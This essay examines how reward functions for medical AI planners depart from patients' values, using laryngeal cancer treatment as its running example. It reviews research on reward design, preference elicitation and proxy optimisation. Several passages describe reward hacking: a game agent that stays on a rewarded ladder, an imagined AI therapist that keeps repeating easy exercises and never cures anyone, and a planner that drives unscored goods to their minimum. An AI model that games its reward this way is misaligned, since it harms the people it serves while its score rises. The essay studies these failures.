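The scores need careful interpretation because they come from a reward written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1. They measure how well each policy matches that model's standard of good treatment, and two language models could well produce similar standards. Xu and colleagues also measured how often each policy agreed with doctors' decisions for patients who survived. On sepsis, the policy trained only on survival agreed 25.4% of the time, against 27.7% for medR. On dialysis doses, it agreed 50.8%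 of the time, against 66.4% for medR. This is a more independent check, but agreeing with doctors isn't the same as helping patients, and a policy that always agreed with doctors couldn't improve on their decisions.

Their explanation of why survival-only rewards are weak is still persuasive. A robust patient may survive bad treatment and a very ill one may die despite excellent treatment, so the final outcome is weak evidence of which decisions helped. More data would reduce this problem, but would not help with the omission of speech in the voice case.

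Rewarding changes in health also gives a different objective from adding up health over time. Suppose two patients start with a health score of 0.2 and are both at 0.8 two days later, but one reaches 0.8 on the first day and the other on the second.

| Patient | Start | Day 1 | Day 2 | Sum of daily scores | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick recovery | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
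| Slow recovery | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

A QALY maximiser prefers the quick recovery because it includes an extra good day. When the reward is the change in score, the intermediate scores cancel out, leaving only the difference between the last score and the first. The same happens with medR's discounting and shrinking score, so apart from treatment costs, the total depends on where the patient starts, where they end up and when. That may suit intensive care, where the main aim is to get the patient out in good condition. It would be a very poor measure of well-being over a life, because decades of misery would not lower the total if the last day was good.

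### Whether to train on the trade-offs

A planner needs both predictions, such as the chance of surviving surgery, and values, such as the worth of a year without speech. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found that building values into the training of a predictive model, so that it learns most about what matters most, can backfire. They tested this on programs that classify images.

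The main example is detecting pneumonia from chest X-rays. Suppose missing a case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. An engineer can put this ratio into the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, or train the program with an ordinary loss function and apply the ratio to its predictions afterwards.

The researchers trained a network both ways, five times each, and judged the results by the 99-to-1 standard. The average loss was 0.805 with weighted training and 0.749 with weights applied afterwards, about 7% lower. Every run with later weighting had a lower loss than every run with weighted training. Later weighting also had the lower average loss in all seven comparisons, which included other chest conditions and ordinary photographs. The gains in the final classifications were smaller, and for two chest conditions there were none on average.

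With a weight of 99 on pneumonia cases, a program that estimates a patient's chance of pneumonia at 10% scores best in training by reporting 92%, and one that estimates it at 50% scores best by reporting 99%. Because these reports are almost the same, the program gains little by learning to tell the two patients apart. Without weights, it scores best by reporting 10% and 50%, so it gains more by learning the features that distinguish them. The engineer can still apply the 99-to-1 ratio after training by treating anyone whose chance of pneumonia is above 1%.

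For the voice case, this suggests estimating survival rates as accurately as possible, without regard to how the patient feels about losing their speech. The planner applies the patient's quality weight and attitude to risk afterwards, when it compares treatments. Keeping these steps separate also means the same survival estimates can be used for the next patient, who may value speech quite differently.

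Autor and colleagues studied classifiers, however. The ventilator and sepsis programs learn the long-run reward of each action directly, so their designers can't separate predictions from values as easily. The result is also not a general law, because under the paper's theory weighted training could do better where the early stages of learning are very easy.

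## Finding where a health reward departs from what the person wants

### The break-even test

In the voice case, surgery scores 6w and radiation scores 4, where w is the quality weight for a year without speech. For a risk-neutral patient, surgery is better only if w is above the break-even value of 4/6, or about 0.67.

A designer can test any doubtful number in a reward the same way, by finding the value at which the two best plans tie and asking whether the person's own value is above or below it. This is usually much easier than measuring the number exactly. If a patient would give up about one year in ten to keep their speech, weights of 0.88 and 0.92 lead to the same plan because both are on the same side of the tie.

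The test can also reveal that something other than the weight is wrong. Suppose a patient, Ruth, says that ten years without speech would be as good as nine with it, so her weight is 0.9. Surgery then scores 5.4 and radiation 4, yet Ruth wants radiation. Caution about risk can't explain this, because a cautious patient would also choose surgery. Unless she has misjudged her own weight or misunderstood the treatments, the score must be missing something worth at least 1.4 healthy years to her.

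### Who would give up years for their voice

McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981), in *Speech and survival*, interviewed 37 healthy volunteers, 12 firefighters and 25 business executives, about choosing between surgery and radiation for a cancer that had fixed the vocal cords in place but had not spread to neighbouring structures. About 60% of patients survived three years after surgery, compared with 30% to 40% after radiation. The researchers measured how each volunteer traded length of life against speech, then used expected utility theory to work out which treatment suited them. About 20% would choose radiation to keep their voices.

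A planner rewarded only for years of life would have recommended surgery to all 37 volunteers. By this analysis, that would have been wrong for about seven of them. The sample is too small to estimate this proportion precisely, and it could easily be 10% or 30% among similar people. Wise, Fried and colleagues (1982), in *Speech and Survival*, also objected that none of the volunteers had cancer. Real patients are often anxious or depressed, which affects how they decide.

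Later researchers did ask patients. In *Impact of a laryngectomy on quality of life* (1997), 20% of 46 people who had lost their larynx said they would accept a shorter life to preserve their voice or their earlier quality of life. This matches the 1981 figure but doesn't confirm it, since these patients had survived the operation and had time to adapt.

When researchers ask patients to rank their goals, survival usually comes first. *Could Primary Chemoradiotherapy in T2 Glottic Cancers Yield Results Comparable* describes a review of 20 studies of head and neck cancer in which cure and survival consistently ranked highest. In *Assessment of Patient Expectations and Preferences Following OPHL*, a study of 71 people whose larynx had been partly removed, 98.6% chose being cured as a priority and 83.1% chose living as long as possible.

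But a ranking doesn't show how much of one goal a patient would give up for another. In *Treatment Priorities in Patients With a History of Laryngeal Cancer*, Upton, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) asked 151 treated patients to imagine a new diagnosis and make 15 choices between treatments that differed in up to seven features. They used the choices to calculate how much each feature mattered. In *Laryngeal cancer treatment decision making*, Upton, Reddy and colleagues (2023) had earlier done the same with 301 healthy adults.

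| Feature | Share of importance, treated patients | Share of importance, healthy adults |
|---|---|---|
| Swallowing | 25.7% | 19.1% |
| Lifespan | 21.5% | 22.2% |
| Chance of cure | 14.0% | 14.9% |
| Breathing | 12.8% | 11.0% |
| Voice | 9.2% | 21.4% |
| Type of treatment | 9.1% | 4.8% |
| Self-image | 7.7% | 6.7% |

The two surveys don't establish that people who have been through treatment care much less about their voice, because they described the worst outcome for the voice differently. The healthy adults had to imagine communicating only by non-verbal means, while the patients had to imagine losing their natural voice but speaking with the help of rehabilitation. A feature's share depends on the gap between its best and worst levels, so the milder wording alone would lower the patients' share for voice. Upton and colleagues say that the two sets of results can't be compared directly.

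For the same reason, the shares aren't quality weights, so a designer can't use 9.2% as a weight in a reward. The survey also splits survival between lifespan and cure, which together account for 35.5%, so swallowing's top rank doesn't show that patients care more about it than about survival.

### How treatment has changed

Radiation alone is no longer the main alternative to surgery. Upton and colleagues explain that a 1991 trial made chemotherapy with radiation an accepted option, and later work favoured giving the two together (chemoradiation). For cancers like those in the 1981 study, *Open partial or transoral laryngectomy* cites a 2023 meta-analysis with five-year survival of 54.2% after surgery, 52.7% after chemoradiation and 40.8% after radiation alone. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. *Survival outcomes of the patients with advanced laryngeal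 squamous cell carcinoma* also found no significant difference among 834 patients in a Japanese registry, though doctors had chosen each patient's treatment. For more advanced tumours, surgery still appears to give better survival.

Keeping the larynx doesn't guarantee good health, however. Hamilton, Pedersen and colleagues (2018), in *A comparison of attitudes to laryngeal cancer treatment outcomes*, put time trade-off questions to 49 patients treated for head and neck cancer. The table combines the patients' average answers with the survival rates from the meta-analysis.

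| | Surgery | Chemoradiation |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year survival | 0.542 | 0.527 |
| Quality weight if treatment goes well | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Quality weight with complications | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Survival × weight if treatment goes well | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Survival × weight with complications | 0.25 | 0.19 |

Chemoradiation is slightly better if both treatments go well, and surgery is clearly better if both lead to complications. If complications are equally likely after either treatment, surgery is better when their probability is above about 27%. The calculation is rough because it mixes averages from different groups of patients. But it suggests that a planner choosing between these treatments today should estimate the risk of complications carefully, since a small survival advantage is no longer enough to decide between them.

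### Tracing a disagreement to its source

To find out why a reward ranks plans differently from the person, the designer can start with the plan that scores highest and the plan the person wants. The designer then changes one feature of the plans at a time and asks the person to choose again. If the person chooses the higher-scoring plan once a feature is removed, that feature is probably the cause of the mismatch. The table gives a question to ask for each common cause.

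| Possible cause | Question for the person | What to correct |
|---|---|---|
| The score omits a good | Would you still choose radiation if surgery didn't affect this part of your life? | Add the good to the reward |
| The weight is wrong | How many years with speech would be as good to you as ten without it? | Use the person's own weight |
| The person values health only as a means | Would you still want better health if it didn't help you do this? | Reward the activity that health makes possible |
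| The person dislikes the method | If both treatments had the same results, would you mind which one you had? | Add a cost for the treatment itself |
| The want rests on error or weak will | Now that you know this, or have had time to think, do you still want the same thing? | Leave the reward alone if the want changes |

**The score omits something she values.** Suppose Ruth swims every day. Removing the larynx leaves a permanent opening in the neck for breathing, which makes swimming dangerous. She gave her weight of 0.9 in answer to a question about speech alone. If she would choose surgery that left no opening, the reward is wrong because it omits swimming.

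The voice case also omits a harm, because it scores life after radiation as full health even though radiation can damage swallowing. Swallowing matters a great deal to treated patients. If we instead give life after radiation the 0.73 that Hamilton's patients gave to chemoradiation that goes well, radiation scores 2.92 instead of 4, and the break-even weight for surgery falls from 0.67 to 0.49.

**The weight may be wrong.** Suppose the 0.9 came from Ruth's surgeon, and Ruth thinks ten years without speech are only as good as six with it. Her weight is then 0.6, which makes radiation score higher than surgery and removes the disagreement.

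Professionals can misjudge their patients in either direction. In *Impact of a laryngectomy on quality of life*, 46% of 13 health care providers thought their patients would accept a shorter life to keep the larynx, more than twice the proportion of patients who would. Hamilton and colleagues questioned 73 staff, who gave every outcome a higher weight than patients did. The gap was widest for chemoradiation with complications, which staff weighted at 0.49 and patients at 0.36. A designer should therefore get the weight from the patient, though this is also difficult.

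A health reward can depart from what a person wants when he values his health as a means to something else. Suppose a man looks after his knees because he loves walking in the mountains. A planner that scores only the condition of his knees tells him to stay at home. His knees last longer, but he gives up the walks he was protecting them for. If he would rather have five years of mountain walks and then bad knees, the reward is wrong. It should score the walks, and count his knees only for the other things they let him do.

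Some people mind an operation even when they don't mind its results. A reward that depends only on the patient's health afterwards can't represent this, but a reward can also depend on the action taken. Suppose a patient has a weight of 0.7, so surgery scores 4.2 and radiation 4. If avoiding the operation itself is worth half a healthy year to them, the designer should subtract 0.5 from surgery, which brings it to 3.7, below radiation.

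The evidence is mixed on how common such dislikes are. In the 2023 survey of healthy adults, the type of treatment mattered least to 70% of participants and most to nobody. *Quality compared to quantity of life in laryngeal cancer* (Hamilton, Bins and colleagues, 2016) likewise found that how well patients could function afterwards affected their answers more than which treatment they had.

*Post-Neoadjuvant Surveillance and Surgery as Needed Compared with Post-Neoadjuvant Surgery on Principle* describes an experiment in which patients with cancer of the oesophagus were willing to give up 16% in survival probability to avoid having the oesophagus removed. Quality of life was a separate factor in the experiment, which suggests that they minded the operation itself. But they may still have been thinking of its after-effects, so a designer should ask which treatment a person would prefer if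 the results were the same.

A patient may choose a treatment because they misjudge its effects. For example, they may choose chemoradiation expecting to eat and speak as before. Upton and colleagues suggest that people expect treatment for cancer of the "voice box" to change their voice, but may not expect it to change their swallowing so much. Patients can also be too pessimistic about surgery. *Chemoradiotherapy but Not Radiotherapy Alone for Larynx Preservation in T3* points out that, with voice rehabilitation, "living without a larynx does not mean living without a voice".

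Weak will is different, because the person already knows the facts. Suppose a patient decides on seven weeks of radiation after careful thought, but each morning wants to skip that day's session because it is unpleasant. If he regrets each session he misses and asks for help to keep going, the planner should follow his considered decision.

### When the want may be at fault

The reward is wrong if it omits something that is good for the person, gives something the wrong weight, or treats a means as an end. It is also wrong if it ignores a dislike of the method that the person would still have after reflection. The person's want may be mistaken if it depends on a false belief or a passing temptation.

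A designer who trusts the reward will find it convenient to blame the person, so the designer should have evidence before calling a want mistaken. The designer should name the false belief, correct it and see whether the person changes their mind. If Ruth learns that she could still hold conversations after surgery and now wants the operation, her earlier want was based on a false belief. If she still wants radiation, the designer has to keep looking for something missing from the reward.

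Even after reflection, a person can prefer death to surgery. In *Voice humanism and the soul*, the surgeon Strome (2026) describes five women who chose to die rather than lose the larynx. When asked as death approached, none said she would have chosen differently. All five said they would have considered a transplant or an operation that conserved the larynx, so they apparently did not object to surgery itself. One surgeon's recollections of five patients can't show how often people feel this way, but they make it hard to dismiss every such choice as panic.

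Sometimes both the reward and what the person wants need correcting. A patient may want radiation because nobody has told them how it affects swallowing, while the designer has left swallowing out of the reward. Telling the patient corrects only what they want, so the designer still has to add swallowing to the reward and run the break-even test again.

### What strong optimisation does to an incomplete reward

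An incomplete reward becomes more dangerous as the planner gains ways to raise its score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. They note that this need not be bad for the person, because the lowest value may be tolerable. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which it is very bad.

In their model, the person's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute, and each attribute has a minimum value. The machine's score is continuous and rises with each attribute the score includes, and the machine keeps raising the score until it approaches its maximum.

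The theorem has two conditions:

- For every level of utility, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a compact set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level.
- The floor of some omitted attribute is low enough.

Under these conditions, optimising the incomplete score eventually brings the person's utility down to any chosen level or lower, though a lower level requires a lower floor. This holds for every incomplete score of the kind described, however the machine optimises it. Such a general guarantee requires the first condition. Without it, the machine can maximise some incomplete score while the person's utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

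Diminishing returns are the usual reason why the first condition holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained by spending a little more of the limited resource on it. The condition holds if three things are true:

- The sensitivity of each attribute never rises as the attribute increases, and eventually shrinks towards zero.
- Utility and resource use are both sums of separate amounts for each attribute.
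- Raising an attribute by one unit always uses at least some fixed minimum of resources.

For example, suppose a person has 16 waking hours a day to split between health and everything else, and their true utility is the sum of the square roots of the hours spent on each.

| Hours on health | Hours on everything else | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 5.46 |
| 8 | 8 | 5.66 |
| 12 | 4 | 5.46 |
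| 16 | 0 | 4 |

At first, a planner that scores only health helps the person by moving from 4 hours of health to 8. Each hour after that takes away more than it adds, but the planner continues because its own score is still rising. The last hour adds only 0.13 in health and takes a full point from everything else. This person would have been better off with a planner that could only find timetables with up to 8 hours of health than with one that found the highest health score.

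The example also shows why the floor matters. Nobody can spend less than zero hours with friends, so utility never falls below 4. If the planner could also run up debts or ruin friendships to gain more health, the person could end up far worse off.

The model probably overstates the danger in some real cases. It assumes that raising any attribute always leaves less room for the others, but friendship and enjoyable work often improve health. A planner that accounts for this will keep some of both, even if its reward includes neither. But it will keep only as much as health requires, which may be much less than the person wants.

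### Treating a means as an end

Rewarding more things can also cause trouble. Designers often reward steps towards a goal, such as stable vital signs in intensive care, so that a program learns faster. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small reward for such a step can lead to the worst possible policy.

The model has three states: an ordinary state with a reward of 0, an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and a goal state with a large reward, M. In the ordinary and intermediate states, the planner can either stay or try to move on. An attempt to leave the ordinary state reaches the intermediate state with only a small probability, ε. Moving on from the intermediate state always leads to the goal, and the goal always leads back to the ordinary state. The planner maximises its long-run average reward per step.

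Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. The best policy is to always move on, which earns an average of 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer then rewards progress by giving the intermediate step +2 instead of −1. Moving on earns an average of 1 per step under the new reward, but staying at the intermediate step earns 2, so the planner stays there forever. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the lowest average possible.

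This change is tiny compared with the reward of 100 for reaching the goal. The intermediate step has a negative reward but a high value, meaning that it leads to large rewards later. A designer's reward that mixes true reward with value shows what Marklund and colleagues call conflation. In this example, a mixture of about 97% reward and 3% value gives the intermediate step roughly +2. Marklund and colleagues prove that in their model any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, produces the worst policy if M is large enough and ε small enough.

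Conflation can also arise when a program learns its reward from a person's choices. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream because she wants to be healthy, though she hates vegetables. A program that infers from this choice that she enjoys vegetables will keep serving them, when it should look for healthier ice cream. Marklund and colleagues prove that a standard way of learning rewards can make this mistake. If people choose between single steps according to where each step leads, the program learns each state's value instead of its reward.

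One medical example is an imaginary AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In exposure therapy, a patient might first resist the urge to wash their hands for one minute, then for gradually longer periods. A therapist program that learned from transcripts of human therapists might count each short success as a reward. A cured patient leaves and provides no more rewards, so the program could keep repeating one-minute exercises and never cure anyone.

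Marklund and colleagues cite a similar case from a 2018 study, in which a program playing the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Its learned reward gave credit for reaching the top of the ladder, so it stayed there indefinitely.

According to Marklund and colleagues, this failure is likely when states with high reward are hard to revisit and some state with low reward but high value is easy to revisit. Medicine often meets both conditions, since a patient usually recovers once but can attend any number of appointments. However, the theorem covers only the three-state model, and Marklund and colleagues accept that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings. It is still unclear how often the problem occurs in practice.

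One remedy is to reward changes in a patient's progress, as medR does with health scores, so that the program gets no extra credit when a patient relapses and improves again. Earlier research showed how to build such rewards without changing which policies rank highest. Yousuf and colleagues' ventilator reward uses a simpler safeguard, an hourly penalty.

### When a proxy is good enough

If a patient's weight for life without speech is between 0.75 and 0.95, and the reward omits nothing else the patient cares about, surgery is the better choice at every weight in that range, so even a planner that counts only years of life will choose correctly.

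If the range includes the break-even weight, the designer should work out how many healthy years a mistake would lose. For a risk-neutral patient, wrongly choosing surgery loses 4 − 6w healthy years, which is 0.1 at a weight of 0.65 and 1 at a weight of 0.5. A loss of 0.1 may be acceptable in a minor decision. In the voice case, there is no good reason to risk even that loss, because the choice is permanent and asking the patient takes very little time.

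A proxy is also good enough if the planner can't affect the attributes the proxy omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that when every omitted attribute stays fixed, and the proxy values the remaining ones as the person does, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But keeping the omitted attributes fixed can leave the planner with nothing to do. If the person in the example already uses all 16 hours, the planner can't add an hour of health without taking one from something else. If two of the hours are idle, it can use those for health.

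When the planner has to make trade-offs, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small improvements in an incomplete score still benefit the person if the score includes the attributes with the highest sensitivity and values them as the person does. If the person spends 4 hours on health and 12 on everything else, an extra hour of health is worth more than an extra hour of anything else, so a score for health alone is a good guide. At 8 hours each, an extra hour of either is worth the same, and the person should stop the planner or change its score.

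This guarantee holds only if the planner moves slowly enough for the person to step in, and reduces the omitted attributes only as much as it needs to improve the others. It does not hold if the planner might destroy much of what the person cares about for a tiny gain in health. In the worst case, the safest choice is to switch the planner off at once.

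## Learning how this person weighs health against other things

The voice patient's planner has to determine whether she values ten years without speech more or less than about 6.7 years with it. It can ask her or try to infer the answer from her behavior.

### Asking the patient

The quickest method is to ask a single time trade-off question. It gives the planner a number, but many people have never thought about such a trade and might give a different number a week later.

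Choosing between two described futures is easier than naming a number, and each choice narrows the range of possible weights. If the patient prefers ten years without speech to eight with it, the weight she gives a year without speech is above 0.8 of a year with it. If she prefers the eight years, the weight is below 0.8, and the next question can offer her a shorter life with speech. A planner comparing only two treatments can start by asking about the weight at which they would be equally good for her, and one accurate answer is then enough to choose between them. Treatments that differ in many ways take more questions, as in Upton and colleagues' surveys.

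How people weigh health against other things also changes with their circumstances. Zhong and Wang (2026), in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning*, describe a student with epilepsy who lives in a city. He might accept a higher risk of seizures, and give up driving, because the drugs that control seizures dull his thinking. After moving to the suburbs, he might accept duller thinking to reduce his seizures and be able to drive. A planner that asked him only once would keep using his old answer, so it makes sense to repeat the questions before each new treatment.

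*Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Zitovsky, Zou and colleagues, 2023) describes BEST, a trial that measures how patients weigh treatment outcomes against each other. It compares treatments for chronic low back pain in two stages. Before each stage, patients make 12 choices between described scenarios and rank three outcomes. After each treatment, they rate their satisfaction from one to seven. Satisfaction is the hardest answer to interpret, because a patient may be satisfied either because everything went well or because she cares little about what went badly. Zitovsky and colleagues advise researchers to measure stable, long-term trade-offs rather than passing satisfaction with a treatment.

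### Inferring weights from behaviour

A planner that watches someone's choices needs a theory of how her wants lead to them. The usual one is a noisy-choice formula. If she chooses between A and B, the chance that she picks A is

P(A) = exp(β × U(A)) / [exp(β × U(A)) + exp(β × U(B))]

where U is her utility and β (beta) measures how reliably she picks the better option. When β is 0, she chooses at random. When β is very large, she almost always picks what is better for her.

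Suppose β is 1, utility is measured in healthy years, and she must choose between ten years without speech and seven with it. If her weight on a year without speech is 0.9, the options are worth 9 and 7, and she picks the ten years 88% of the time. If her weight is 0.5, they are worth 5 and 7, and she picks the ten years only 12% of the time. The planner can therefore infer from her choice which weight is more likely.

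The formula treats mistakes as random slips that become rarer as more is at stake, but many real mistakes are systematic. A patient who doesn't know that radiation can damage swallowing will err in the same direction every time, and the planner will conclude that she cares little about swallowing.

More observations don't solve this problem, because the formula depends only on β multiplied by the difference in utility. Someone who cares twice as much but chooses half as reliably therefore behaves in the same way. Reversing the signs of both β and the utilities also leaves every prediction unchanged, so the planner could interpret the same choices as those of a person who reliably picks what she wants least.

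Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that any behaviour is compatible with any set of wants, given a suitable account of how the person turns wants into choices. Suppose a man goes on smoking after treatment for cancer of the larynx. He may value smoking above his health and be acting sensibly, or he may value his health more and keep giving in to temptation. Both explanations can predict all of his smoking, so his smoking alone can't show which he values more.

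Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle the matter either, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any. One such explanation is that a person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does, mistakes included.

A designer who uses a person's behaviour to infer what he wants must also assume what counts as a mistake. It is reasonable to treat regret as a sign of error, and if a smoker regretted each cigarette, this assumption would favour his health. But the assumption comes from the designer's view of people, not from the record of what he smoked.

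### The patient's weights and the doctor's

Doctors choose most of the treatments in hospital records, so a program that infers a reward from those choices learns how doctors weigh outcomes, along with their habits and mistakes. In a randomised trial, treatments are assigned by chance and don't show how anyone weighs outcomes. Zitovsky and colleagues therefore rule out inferring a reward from expert behaviour in such trials.

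Clinical notes raise the same problem. Suppose a program learns from notes on patients with sepsis to reward the courses of treatment that doctors describe as going well. It may detect setbacks that vital signs don't show, but its reward reflects the doctors' priorities, because they decide what to write down and what to call a good recovery. That may be acceptable in sepsis, where many patients are too ill to answer questions. For the voice patient, it is a poor substitute for asking, since staff can misjudge how patients weigh outcomes.

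Another method learns a single reward from people's comparisons of whole courses of events. Zitovsky and colleagues point out that a patient lives through only one course of treatment, so she has nothing to compare it with. The reward also describes a population, but the planner needs one person's weights.

### From a questionnaire to a treatment rule

Zhong and Wang's method, APP-RL, uses questionnaires to learn treatment rules from the records of past patients. It assumes that each patient has a latent preference, h. This is a number that nobody observes directly, and it represents how much she cares about a treatment working compared with avoiding side effects. The function Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns h into a weight between 0 and 1. An h of 0 gives a weight of 0.5, and an h of 1 gives 0.84. The utility of a treatment is

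U = Φ(h) × F + (1 − Φ(h)) × S

where F is efficacy and S is the toxicity score, which has to be higher when side effects are milder.

Suppose a strong drug scores 8 for efficacy and 3 for side effects, and a mild one scores 5 and 7. A patient with an h of 0.5 gives efficacy a weight of 0.69, so the strong drug scores 6.5 and the mild one 5.6. If h is −0.5, the weight is 0.31, and the scores are 4.5 and 6.4. The strong drug scores higher when the weight on efficacy is above about 0.57.

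To estimate h, the program assumes that the chance of a "yes" to each question follows an S-shaped curve:

log(chance of yes / chance of no) = a + b × h

Each question has its own a and b. A question with a large b separates patients well. In one of Zhong and Wang's simulations, the best question has a b of 2.96, and the chance of a "yes" rises from 16% when h is −1 to 99% when h is 1. The worst has a b of 0.16, and the chance rises only from 56% to 64%, so an answer to it gives almost no information about h.

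Neither the patients' preferences nor the values of a and b are known initially. The program starts with a guess at the preferences, finds the a and b that best fit everyone's answers, and uses these to improve its estimates of the preferences. It repeats the last two steps until the numbers barely change.

The program then estimates how each treatment would have worked for patients who didn't receive it. It combines a model of who gets which treatment with a model of the resulting utility. With enough data, the estimate is right if either model is right, as long as the records include everything that affected both treatment and outcome. Finally, the program builds a decision tree that sorts patients into groups and gives each group the treatment with the highest average utility. When there are several stages of treatment, it starts with the last and works backwards.

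This final step is a serious limitation for a planner that serves one person. The tree sorts patients by their characteristics and, at the second stage of the two-stage simulation, by how well the first stage went for them, but not by h. Two patients with the same characteristics and history therefore get the same treatment, even if one cares mostly about efficacy and the other about side effects. Their preferences affect the rule only by changing the average for their group.

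Zhong and Wang tested the method on simulated patients. With two treatments, one stage and ten yes-or-no questions, it found the best treatment for 87.1% of patients after learning from 300 patients, and for 96.6% after learning from 1,000. An earlier method by Butler and colleagues reached 70.6% and 77.3%. With three treatments at each of two stages and 1,000 patients, APP-RL got both treatments right for 82% to 92% of patients, depending on the setting, while guessing would do so for about 11%.

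These figures are little help in judging whether the method respects individual preferences. In the one-stage simulations, the researchers generated the outcomes so that the best treatment depended on only two or three patient characteristics, not on the patient's h. The best rule was also a tree, which favours a program that builds trees. When the best rule in the two-stage simulation wasn't a tree, accuracy fell by roughly ten percentage points.

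### Keeping the patient's own weights

Latent Utility Q-Learning, the method that Zitovsky and colleagues propose, uses the patient's estimated weights directly when it chooses her treatment. Each patient has a weight for each outcome, and the weights add up to 1. At the last stage, the program computes

expected utility = sum over outcomes of (expected weight × expected outcome)

The planner estimates the weights from all the patient's answers and predicts outcomes from the records of past patients. Two people with identical medical histories can therefore get different treatments if their weights differ. Separating values from predictions also fits what Autor and colleagues found about training classifiers.

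Multiplying the two estimates is valid only if, once we know the patient's history and answers, also knowing her weights would not help predict how she will respond. This condition fails if, for example, patients who care most about pain relief are also the most careful to take their pills, and nothing in their history or answers reflects this. APP-RL makes a similar assumption.

The tests again used simulated patients, this time modelled on the BEST trial. The table shows the average gain in utility, on a scale of 0 to 10, over the treatments that patients received in the simulated trial.

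| What the rule maximises | 300 patients | 1,200 patients | 4,800 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes weighted by the true weights | 0.169 | 0.202 | 0.303 |
| Outcomes weighted by the estimated weights | 0.155 | 0.189 | 0.288 |
| Plain average of the outcomes | 0.148 | 0.180 | 0.277 |
| Latest satisfaction rating | 0.076 | 0.153 | 0.341 |

Estimating personal weights improved on the plain average by only about 0.01. Even the true weights added less than 0.03, so knowing them helped little in this simulation. Satisfaction alone did worst with few patients and best with 4,800. A noisy rating becomes more useful as the number of patients grows, but that doesn't explain why satisfaction alone beat a rule with access to the true weights.

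The evidence for repeated questionnaires is somewhat better. In simulations with 600 patients, the gap between estimated and true weights shrank from 0.087 with two stages of treatment to 0.049 with eight. Over the same range, the gain from using satisfaction alone fell from 0.673 to 0.506.

### Alternatives to a weighted sum

A planner can also leave the trade-off to the patient. Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson (2014), in *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes*, propose a rule that can recommend more than one treatment. For each outcome, the designer sets the smallest difference that matters clinically. With two treatments and two outcomes, the rule recommends a single treatment if it is meaningfully better on one outcome and not meaningfully worse on the other. Otherwise it offers both.

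In the voice case, surgery raises the chance of survival by 20 percentage points and radiation preserves speech, so the planner would offer both without anyone having to say how many years of life a voice is worth. The rule can still screen out bad options, such as a third treatment that removed the larynx and had a survival rate of 35%.

Laber and colleagues show why this caution can be worthwhile. In simulations where the two outcomes often favoured different treatments, a weighted sum with slightly wrong weights could do almost as badly as always picking the worse treatment from the recommended set. A clinician assumed to pick the better one 75% of the time did consistently well whatever the patient's preference.

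However, the rule may not narrow the choice at all. Laber and colleagues applied it to a schizophrenia trial in which some patients had stopped their first drug because of side effects. The drug olanzapine reduced symptoms more than the alternatives but caused more weight gain, and the rule recommended both options for all of these patients. For most patients whose first drug hadn't worked, it recommended clozapine alone. With several stages of treatment, the rule tends to recommend more options, because it keeps any early treatment that some acceptable later choice would justify. Laber and colleagues' program found 61,659 acceptable rules for choosing the later treatment in the schizophrenia data.

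A patient who can't give weights may still be able to say what matters most. In *Optimal treatment strategies for prioritized outcomes*, Duke, Laber and colleagues (2024) rank the outcomes by priority. The planner keeps the plans that come close enough to the best result on the top outcome, then narrows those to the plans that do well enough on the next, and so on down the list. If no remaining plan does well enough on an outcome, the planner picks the one that does best on it.

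If this method puts survival first and ignores differences of up to 5 percentage points, it chooses surgery for everyone, even a patient who would give up nine of her ten years to keep her voice. If the designer raises the threshold to 25 points, it chooses radiation for everyone. The threshold therefore acts as a weight, and a designer could easily set it without realising that it determines which treatment is chosen.

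The priority rule can lead to much worse results on lower-ranked outcomes. In one of Duke and colleagues' simulations, it averaged 1.296 on the first outcome and 0.189 on the second, while a rule that maximised the plain average of all three outcomes scored 0.791 and 1.293. Compared with that rule, the priority rule gained about 0.5 on the first outcome and lost about 1.1 on the second, which is a bad trade for someone who cares only slightly more about the first.

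The ranking led to much smaller losses in real data from an HIV prevention trial with 1,024 adolescent men who have sex with men. The top priority was avoiding condomless sex with casual partners. The estimated success rate was 91% under the priority rule, compared with 79% to 83% under the trial's four fixed programmes, and HIV testing was about as common as before. Duke and colleagues also estimate which weighted sum best reproduces the priority rule. A designer could use that sum to show a patient what her ranking implies before acting on it.

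*Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (Vamplew et al., 2018) goes further and proposes that AI systems keep a separate score for each objective instead of combining them into one reward from the start. In the voice case, the planner would report 6 expected years of life for surgery, none with normal speech, and 4 for radiation, all with normal speech. Neither plan is better on both counts. If the patient later gives normal speech more or less weight, the planner can compare the plans again without repeating its predictions.

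Separate scores also allow rules that no weighted sum can express, such as a minimum level for each objective. But the number of plans that no other plan beats on every objective can grow very quickly as objectives and stages are added. The planner has to compute and store all of these plans, and somebody must choose among them. Zhong and Wang suggest extending their own method to produce such a set, which would have the same drawbacks.

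### When to ask

Suppose the planner's evidence so far gives an 80% chance that the voice patient's weight is 0.9 and a 20% chance that it is 0.5. She is risk-neutral.

| Her weight | Probability | Surgery | Radiation | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 4 | Surgery |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 3 | 4 | Radiation |

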